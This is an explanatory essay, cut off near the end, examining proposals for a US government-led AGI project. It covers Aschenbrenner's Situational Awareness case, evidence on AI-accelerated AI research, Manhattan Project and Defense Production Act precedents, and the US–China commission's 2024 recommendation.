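# Proposals for a US national AGI project: the case for it, the alternatives and the evidence

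## What a national AGI project is and why it is proposed now

A US national AGI project would be a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Its usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that gave the United States the atomic bomb. Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead AI development today. Since 2024 a handful of writers and one congressional commission have argued that the government should lead the work, take it over or direct it closely. Others have responded with plans to slow AI development or leave it to several companies.

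Most people in this debate worry less about AGI than about the superintelligence that might follow it, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Building either takes enormous amounts of compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Much of the argument is about spies because anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the compute that went into it.

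A project is government-led if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. A ministry that buys AI services from a company, or sets security rules for its data centres, influences that company but does not run an AGI project. A government-led project does not require nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of the company.

### Three claims that often travel together

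People who say that America "needs a Manhattan Project for AI" may be claiming that superintelligence is only a few years away, that the government will end up in charge of building it, or that the government ought to be in charge. The first two claims are forecasts, and the third is a recommendation that doesn't follow from them. Someone can expect the government to take over and dread it, or think superintelligence is decades off and still want the state to run the work for security reasons.

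Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose June 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, started much of the current argument, makes all three claims. But in the essay *IV. The Project*, he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the national security state will step in, whether or not anyone likes it. The AI 2027 forecasters share much of his view of the technology but recommend a slowdown agreed with China.

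### Why a lead of months could matter

These writers share the premise that, because AI development is cognitive work, AI that is good enough at it could speed up the development of its successors, which would then speed it up further. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that this loop might produce.

While two rival AI projects work at today's pace, a three-month lead hardly matters. But suppose AI makes AI research ten times faster, and the leader reaches that speed-up three months before the follower. In those three months, the leader makes thirty months of progress at the old pace. This is the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's remark that a lead of months could be decisive in a military conflict. It is also behind the fear of theft, since a rival who copies the leader's model weights closes the gap in an afternoon.

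This argument depends on the size of the speed-up, which is disputed. If the speed-up is twofold rather than tenfold, the same three-month lead is worth six months of progress, which is useful but a poor reason to reorganise an industry.

Speeding up researchers also does not speed up progress equally, because experiments need compute as well as people. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress would double if everyone at a company worked about five times faster. It reads a model by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027) as implying that doubling progress would take a speedup of about eight times. Anthropic's own estimate was closer to forty. If each further doubling required the same speedup, which is only an assumption, tenfold progress would require research labour to be about 200 times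 faster on Redwood's guess and about 1,000 times faster on the AI Futures figure. The tenfold example therefore describes a world in which AI does nearly all the research, rather than one in which it helps people write code.

### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

Two companies have published figures on this. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the company's agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) produced was high-level planning. Over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least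 one human intervention.

OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures. Without human intervention, agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Results also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's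 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led an estimated 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level of automation. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level at which AI collaborates, and none of it was fully autonomous. There is some reason to doubt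 the results because Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's contribution, but grading alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Neither set of figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 once the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which by itself would raise the pace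 to roughly 1.7 times the historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The speed-up is hard to see from outside the companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, pointed out that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. The reason, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the faster trend shows up clearly only when the data include models that Anthropic has built but not released. If that is right, a government relying on public information would learn of an intelligence explosion late.

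Forecasters draw very different conclusions from all this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the AI-driven part of the speed-up was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. They now expect that sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down, a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the best human team working without AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's internal data. Naam found that the original AI 2027 scenario's projection for the length of task that agents complete with 80% success was 111 times too long compared with real work at OpenAI.

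The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how fast agents are improving on tests and the other how reliably they do messy work. But they point to opposite conclusions about whether the loop will close soon. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position in between. Davidson argues that a near-doubling of speed with no obvious shortage of compute rules out the strongest sceptical view, that extra research labour achieves little without more chips. A shortage could still slow research later, however, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

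There is decent evidence for a speed-up of about two at one company on one kind of task, but the tenfold speed-up that would make a short lead militarily important is still a forecast.

### The Manhattan Project

Supporters of a national AGI project cite several facts about the Manhattan Project, including its slow start. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened afterwards. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments would lead to the first reactor, waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was coming, and the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December of that year. Aschenbrenner tells this story to show that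 a slow government response doesn't mean the state will stay out of AGI. That is a reasonable point, but on that reading government inaction can never count as evidence against his forecast.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product in a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the modern equivalent at about $100 billion, a figure it takes from Aschenbrenner. It notes that this is roughly what OpenAI and its partners pledged to spend each year on Stargate, a single private data-centre programme. Only the government could have paid for the bomb in 1942, but private investors are already spending on that scale on AI, so the case for a national project has to rest on something other than funding.

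The Army took charge in 1942 and relied on contractors to build most of the project. DuPont designed and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California held the contract for the Los Alamos laboratory. The government owned the plants and the product and set the schedule, while the companies remained private. By the definition above, this was a government-led project without nationalisation, and several of today's proposals are for something similar.

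Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. The War Department hid the spending inside broad lines of the Army budget, and legislators voted for it without knowing its purpose until 1944, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson and other officials briefed a few congressional leaders. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, dropped his questions about the plants at Stimson's request. He got a full account of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, which was receiving designs from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

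### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the law people most often mention as a way for the government to direct AI companies without buying them. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate scarce materials, and can offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. For AI, the obvious use would be to give a government training run priority for chips or data-centre capacity. The act also gives the government some power to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act's original powers to requisition property lapsed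 in 1953, so a president could not use it today to take over an AI company. No court has settled whether the act could be used to force a company to train a model against its will.

### The proposals in order

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*, with its forecast and defence of a government effort called The Project.
- November 2024: the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.
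- April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the US government draws steadily closer to the leading company.
- July 2025: the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes open global investment, in which regulated companies with shareholders around the world build AGI.
- July 2026: more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development.
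- July 2026: the AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to about 2040.

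## Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

### Who Aschenbrenner is

Leopold Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022 and the charity closed as a result. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched how people could steer AI systems far smarter than themselves.

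OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher…*, a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025), reports his account that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the company. He believed the real reason was an earlier memo warning that OpenAI's defences against foreign theft were badly inadequate. According to the profile, OpenAI replied that his security warnings had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Whoever is right, the memo shows that he held his view on espionage before he had a book-length essay or an investment fund to promote.

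He launched the fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essays. It bet on companies that make chips, run data centres or supply power, and it grew quickly until July 2026, when chip shares fell and its lenders demanded more collateral. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund sold most of its public holdings to the rival fund Citadel and survived with about $10 billion, down from $45 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) says the fund had more than $20 billion before the crisis and still holds a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

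A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that some AI safety researchers think Aschenbrenner sold out by turning their warnings into a pitch to investors. He does have a financial interest in people believing that AGI is near. It is less clear that he benefits financially if people want the government to run it, since a takeover on poor terms would hurt Anthropic's shareholders. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) interprets the fund as a hedge, a way to collect private profits before the government takes over. Aschenbrenner's financial interest is a reason to check his forecasts of AI progress against other people's, but it does little to discredit his argument about who should be in charge.

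### Five reasons for state control

Aschenbrenner argues for a government-led project in *The Project*, the fourth part of his essay series. In such a project, the state controls training and acquires the model. Several of his reasons, though not all, would equally support a weaker arrangement in which agencies guard and advise private companies.

Aschenbrenner first argues that superintelligence will probably make the entire US military arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He expects adversaries to have superhuman hacking abilities, engineered pathogens, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy American nuclear weapons before anyone launched them, so the first use of superintelligence would be defence. If he is right, the government must obtain the technology and rebuild its forces around it, but it doesn't have to run the laboratory. The US Air Force, for example, buys bombers that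 private companies design. Aschenbrenner nearly concedes this when he writes that the work will be a defence project "whether nominally private or not".

Aschenbrenner considers the threat from spies enough to justify a government project by itself. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect its model weights once China's Ministry of State Security makes stealing them its top priority. Protecting them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for classified material) and physical defence of the data centres. A theft would also undo the company's safety work, because the thief could run the model without the owner's precautions.

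Yet government agencies could do nearly everything on that list at a company's own site. Defence contractors already work under security clearances and government inspection. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the minimum was for intelligence agencies to run security for the AI companies. That would involve the state heavily, but the companies would still decide what to train.

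Aschenbrenner's next reason is that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. The executive would not need the staff to cooperate, since AI would be doing most of their jobs by then. Patel replied that several companies would hold one another in check, as they do in other vital industries. Aschenbrenner answered that a six-month lead might leave only one company that mattered, and that two or three close rivals would race one another. This is a strong argument against giving one executive command of superintelligence, but it does not show that the president should have it. For that, Aschenbrenner relies on a separate argument about old institutions.

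He then considers regulation and rejects it as too slow. He expects the situation to change every week during an intelligence explosion. Suppose safety tests on the newest system give ambiguous results, and some of its developers want to delay the next training run by three months. Intelligence reports then show that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A safety standard that a committee drafted two years earlier would not settle what to do. Competing companies would also struggle to agree to slow down, even if each wanted to use part of its lead to work on safety.

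This is his best reason for letting the government start and stop training, because the choice depends on secret intelligence and puts everyone at risk, not just a company's customers. But the government could have the power to halt training without building anything itself. Patel preferred an arrangement like this, in which several companies stayed in the race, the government helped with their security, and each had to talk to the national security adviser before its next big training run. He also asked whether a government project would end up just as bureaucratic as a regulator. Aschenbrenner answered that safety decisions during an intelligence explosion would be more like wartime decisions and would rely more on a sane chain of command than on slow deliberation. In the essay, though, he writes that he is not confident the project would be competent.

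Finally, he argues that only a state can stabilise the world afterwards. Someone will have to deter attacks on data centres, protect power grids and other infrastructure from new kinds of hacking, shut down dangerous AI projects elsewhere and enforce a non-proliferation agreement to stop more countries from building superintelligence. Companies cannot sign or enforce treaties. But diplomats can negotiate a treaty about technology that private firms own, so this argument bears more on who uses superintelligence than on who builds it.

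Together, Aschenbrenner's reasons make a case for a government-led project. The military and diplomatic arguments support acquiring the model, and the arguments about command and speed support controlling its training. Merging the companies goes further and has weaker support. Aschenbrenner wants the merger to pool Western scientists and chips, and to let the leader slow down without a domestic rival overtaking it.

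### The Burkean argument

Aschenbrenner's argument about superintelligence draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, who distrusted attempts to redesign a society from first principles and thought that long-lasting institutions had been tested in ways that new schemes had not. Aschenbrenner argues that American courts, elections, laws and military norms have restrained the government for more than 200 years, although the armed forces could already kill nearly every civilian in the country. He adds that nobody tries to keep nuclear weapons in check by giving companies their own arsenals.

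He contrasts this with the special governance structures of AI companies, which he says collapsed the first time they were tested. He is referring to November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. In the Patel interview he also cites the *Landfrieden* of the Holy Roman Empire, laws that banned private feuds and sent disputes to court. He considers it a great achievement to have a state that holds the biggest weapons and answers to the law, and he thinks private superintelligence would undo it.

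One failure at one company is a small sample, but the comparison is fair because no AI company has a record anything like the US Constitution's. The objections are about whether that record applies to a government AGI project.

Patel objected that a president with superintelligence would have the same means of staging a coup as a company's chief executive. He said that American institutions had nearly broken several times and that dictatorship has been the normal condition of mankind. He added that the balance between private and public power had also lasted for centuries, so the Burkean case for keeping long-standing arrangements could equally support private development. Aschenbrenner replied that this balance had lasted because the government always had the biggest guns.

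Aschenbrenner's own point about automation raises a deeper difficulty, because the checks he relies on include generals who refuse unlawful orders. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, a president would need fewer people's consent, just as a chief executive would. Aschenbrenner proposes training the AI systems to obey the Constitution and refuse unlawful orders. That might work, but the old checks would then be only as reliable as a new and unproven technique for controlling AI, which should worry anyone who trusts those checks because they are long established.

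Dubach objects instead that Burke would have disliked The Project itself. On this reading, a Burkean would strengthen the governance of AI companies, bring the state in slowly and keep more firms working in parallel, rather than put an industry under one command within a few years. Although the Constitution is old, a merged AGI laboratory under executive control would be as untested as OpenAI's board was. Aschenbrenner can reply that superintelligence will bring rapid upheaval whatever anyone does, and that the old institutions should be in charge of it. That reply is convincing only if the technology advances as fast as he expects.

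### What he proposes

Aschenbrenner expects "a more suave orchestration" than soldiers marching into AI companies. Cloud providers, AI companies and the government would set up a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the Pentagon's relationship with the companies might resemble its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected all this to be under way by sometime between late 2026 and 2028. Dubach points out that by May 2026 there had been no merger and no such spending.

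Aschenbrenner leaves room for outright nationalisation but does not predict it. He considers the role his plan gives private companies unusually large by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one. He also wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. Congress knew almost nothing about the bomb, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials.

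In the interview, Aschenbrenner offered another model, Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the US government helped companies develop Covid vaccines and promised to buy the doses. Patel called this a private effort that the government had merely enabled. The model also fits badly with a merger, because Warp Speed backed several rival vaccine makers in case one failed, whereas The Project would combine rival laboratories into one. Aschenbrenner seems to want the speed of the vaccine programme and the control of a merger, but he doesn't explain how to get both.

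Patel also doubted that a merger would speed anything up. The companies have separate teams, software and chips, and somebody would have to choose among their methods in the middle of a race. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google's merger of its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, which was somewhat messy but had good results. Patel noted that those groups already belonged to the same company and merged at a much earlier stage.

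Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, companies in the project would turn superintelligence into civilian products once the dangerous period had passed, while military uses stayed with the government. He compares this to Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers for the military and then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. He told Patel that other companies could meanwhile release models about two years behind the leaders, as long as these did not help people make weapons.

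Patel asked what everyone else would have left to trade by then. Boeing needed airlines as customers after the war, but a project that already had robot factories, fusion reactors and decades' worth of new science might need nothing from outsiders. Aschenbrenner said he did not know how the economic distribution would work and that it would be "rough". This is a serious gap in a plan that puts off civilian use until the emergency is over, because the people waiting might have no way to make the project keep its promise.

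### What he leaves open

Aschenbrenner says in the essay that he has not worked out several matters, including timing. He would like the government to act a couple of years before an intelligence explosion, so that it has time to improve security, brief officials and build a working laboratory. If it waits until the explosion has begun, foreign spies may already have the model weights. Patel argued for waiting, because nationalisation is hard to reverse and nobody yet knows how fast AI will advance. Aschenbrenner agreed that the government would not act before the danger was clear, and guessed that it would be late, as it was with Covid. But to act early enough to protect the secrets, the government would have to rely on a forecast rather than wait for proof.

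He also leaves open which countries would join. He sketches an inner group of democracies that would build superintelligence together and an outer group that would share the peaceful benefits in return for not building its own.

His last two questions are whether the project would be competent and who would command it. He writes that almost nobody has worked on how to organise it, what its checks and balances would be, or what a sane chain of command would look like. This admission weakens his case, because one of his main complaints about private companies is that they lack a sane chain of command, yet he doesn't describe the one he assumes a government project would have.

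### How the forecast could change the outcome

Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a prediction, so it matters whether believing it would change how people behave. Leicht argues in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* that it would, because investors have little reason to fund a company if progress towards AGI makes it a target for foreign spies and success means the government takes the prize. So far investors have kept investing. Anthropic is planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hedgeweek, and Aschenbrenner's own fund expects to profit. Investors may think a takeover is unlikely, or they may expect the government to pay its contractors well, as it pays Boeing.

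The forecast could also help make itself come true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman that when he read the essays, he imagined some general finishing them and deciding that "This requires action." *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a danger, drawing on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter partly because influential people describe it as one. It argues that Aschenbrenner makes a contest between nations more likely by describing AI as one, and that he gives too little thought to a pause and too little credit to international cooperation. He does discuss a coalition and a non-proliferation deal, but the coalition is meant to win the race against authoritarian powers, and the deal would have other countries give up their own superintelligence projects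 under American leadership. An agreement to slow down before anyone builds superintelligence hardly features in his plan.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on classing superintelligence with nuclear weapons, but it could instead be classed with electricity. Every tank and missile factory needs electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war, yet no government has made its power engineers work in secret for that reason. Armies buy electricity, steel and computers on the open market and keep secret only the last few steps, such as the design of a stealth bomber. If AGI turns out to be a general input that thousands of businesses combine with their own data and tools, the government could guard its military applications and leave the rest of the industry alone.

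The better comparison depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. A nuclear bomb is a weapon as soon as someone assembles it. The AI models of 2024 needed a lot of extra software and context before they could do much, and Aschenbrenner called them "hobbled". He expects superintelligence to need far less help. If the same model can design drugs and break into military networks, there is no separate final step of turning it into a weapon for the government to guard.

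Defenders of the nuclear comparison can also argue that both technologies require a hard early step that a government can watch and control. To make a bomb, a country has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, which takes large plants that are difficult to hide. To train a leading AI model, a company needs a vast data centre full of advanced chips. Dubach points out that states could keep others from the bomb by controlling the physical material, whereas anyone who steals model weights can copy them without limit. A thief would still need chips to run the copies, so controlling compute would help even after a theft. It would help less than controlling plutonium does, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it.

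Aschenbrenner answers the point about civilian uses by saying that nuclear technology "was dual-use too". The government developed the bomb first, and private nuclear power followed. This shows that a technology with peaceful uses can begin as a state project, but it does not address the difficulty of telling the uses apart. Fuel for a typical power station contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs around 90%, so inspectors can distinguish a civilian programme from a military one. With AI, the same weights may serve both purposes.

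Patel also observed that nuclear power arrived about a decade after the bomb, while all the uses of an AI model become available at once. Nuclear fission had no civilian customers in 1942, whereas a government that reserved the best AI for defence today would be taking a product away from people who already depend on it. Patel compared AGI to 100 million extra copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and said nobody would think of nationalising them. Aschenbrenner replied that people would worry about the copies, as they worry about the rise of China, and that superintelligence would be like that rise many times over in a very short period.

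In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison with the Manhattan Project has won out over dozens of other analogies and is misdirecting AI policy. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025. Gibbons finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the model's harm would come later, through other people misusing it, and releasing such a capability to the public has no nuclear parallel.

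The part that Gibbons finds useful is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who cites nuclear command as proof that the state can be trusted with terrible weapons. In the United States, the president alone has the final authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to launch first, most Americans say in polls that they are uneasy about it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Moving superintelligence from a company to a government project commanded the same way would replace one individual's control with another's, unless the project had checks that American nuclear forces lack.

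## The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published a similar proposal in *Situational Awareness*, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended in a few lines that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

### What the commission is

Congress created the commission in October 2000. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that legislators approved China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations with it, but wanted somebody to monitor China and how the executive branch dealt with it.

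The commission has twelve members. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the Senate and the House each choose three, so neither party picks a majority. For example, Cleveland (2024) thanks Senator Mitch McConnell in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* for the appointment in 2009. The members usually hold six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then write an annual report.

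The commission can only advise. It cannot introduce a bill, direct an agency or fund a programme, so the AGI project would exist only if Congress passed a law to create it and funded it. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in its summary of the 2024 report that Congress often does not act on the commission's recommendations.

All twelve members voted for the 2024 report, which gave the AGI programme the backing of people appointed by both parties, something Aschenbrenner's essays lacked. But they were voting on a package of 32 recommendations, most of them about trade, Taiwan and the Chinese military. The members showed their enthusiasm for the AGI programme more clearly by putting it first on their list of the ten most important recommendations.

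### What it recommended

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* recommends that Congress establish and fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commissioners define AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the same day that these are different targets. Surpassing the best minds at everything is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so a company with a government contract would need to know which one it had agreed to build.

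The commissioners then list two specific steps. In the first, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for them to promise purchases far ahead. It makes exceptions for purchases such as submarines and fighter jets, because a longer commitment lets the builder hire workers and order parts early. Companies that build data centres and power plants have a similar need for long commitments.

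Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to items in the AI "ecosystem", so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first.

Neither step gives the government control over training. The word "acquiring" suggests that the government would own the model, but the text would also allow a large subsidy to companies that kept their models. In an interview with Axios (2025), Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both relied on contracts with industry. Both did, but under the Manhattan Project's contracts the government owned the plants and the bomb. The commission did not say whether AGI contracts would work the same way, and the project would be government-led only if they did.

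### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules through which agencies use the Defense Production Act to get orders filled on time. An order for national defence can carry a DO rating, which puts it ahead of unrated orders (most commercial orders are unrated), or a DX rating, which puts it ahead of everything else. The Pentagon keeps DX for a few programmes, such as the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. In 2007 it gave mine-resistant trucks a DX rating because roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq.

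Suppose a factory can build ten large transformers in March, and a power company has ordered all ten. An Army base then orders three with a DO rating, and the AGI project orders eight with a DX rating, also for March. The project gets all eight, the Army base gets two and waits for the third, and the power company waits for all ten. The factory must also put the DX rating on its order for the steel for the project's transformers, and the steel mill must then move that order ahead of its other customers' orders. This extends the priority to suppliers that have never dealt with the government.

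This would help most with shortages inside the United States, such as the shortage of power equipment. It would help less with chips, because the rules bind companies in the United States and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan. The government could get its orders filled first at Nvidia, the American company that designs many of those chips, but a rating would not oblige the plants in Taiwan to make more.

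Rating a whole "ecosystem" could also defeat the purpose, because a priority rating is useful only if most orders don't have it. If every leading AI company could put DX on its orders for chips, memory and transformers, the rating would no longer determine whose orders were filled first, and all their orders would have the same priority as those for the missile submarines.

### What it left out

The commissioners proposed no budget, target date or lead agency. The Pentagon would assign the priority ratings, but the contracts would be the responsibility of "the executive branch", which could mean the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or a new office. The commissioners did not propose rules for how companies should protect their model weights, or a requirement to test one system before training a more capable one. None of the 32 recommendations is about the safety of American AI.

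Aschenbrenner also left much open, but he suggested a budget, a role for the Senate and a merger of the leading laboratories. Under the commission's plan, the companies could stay separate and receive contracts. The plan is much easier to adopt because no company would have to give anything up.

The commission's difference with Aschenbrenner on security is more serious. Its plan would have paid the companies to go faster without requiring them to guard the results. If Aschenbrenner is right about how easily China could steal model weights, the programme would have sped up China's progress as well as America's. The plan also gave nobody the power to delay a risky training run, a power he considered essential.

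The commission could reasonably leave the budget and the choice of lead agency to Congress, since it was making a recommendation rather than drafting a bill. Its omission of security and control of training is harder to excuse, because these are the main reasons people give for involving the government.

### The evidence for a Chinese AGI race

The commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses in 2024, and one of their six hearings was about emerging technologies. They collected much evidence about Chinese industrial policy. USCC describes massive subsidies for high-tech manufacturing, meant to make China self-sufficient and dominant in key sectors. It lists AI last among those sectors, after chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. According to SpaceNews, the commissioners credited state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies for China's progress in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology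 and space. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology.

This is decent evidence that the Chinese government wanted a strong AI industry, but it doesn't show that the government was trying to build AGI. Lovely made this the main point of a critique in the newsletter Obsolete. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's nearly 800 pages, all in the passages recommending the American programme. If that is right, the commissioners cited no testimony about a Chinese AGI effort to support their first recommendation.

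Lovely then looked at China's public statements. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which American hawks often quote. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry, about $190 billion in today's money by Lovely's estimate. A commercial forecast for 2030 put China's AI market at $155 billion and the world's at $827 billion, so the target was only a little above what market analysts already expected for China and less than a quarter of the projected world market. It looks like a plan for a large industry rather than for a technology that would upend the economy. Lovely also noted that Xi Jinping had called for more dialogue on AI when he met President Biden in Peru a few days before the commission reported.

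The 2017 plan is weak evidence either way, though. Chinese officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT, and a government that had since decided to race might well keep quiet about it. Lovely accepted that official statements should be read with some skepticism. Lovely argued only that the commission should have produced evidence that China was racing if it had any, and did not claim that China wasn't.

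The commission might have had evidence that it could not publish. Its members receive classified briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex. But they have limited access to the people who know most about China's intentions. Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained afterwards that the Chinese side had not arranged many of the meetings the delegation wanted, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

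Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commissioners wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the field well had checked the AI passages, which is worrying in a proposal to mobilise an industry, though they don't make the recommendation wrong.

Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The missile gap shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a military build-up for years, but it doesn't show whether the belief about China was false.

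### The commissioners' reasons

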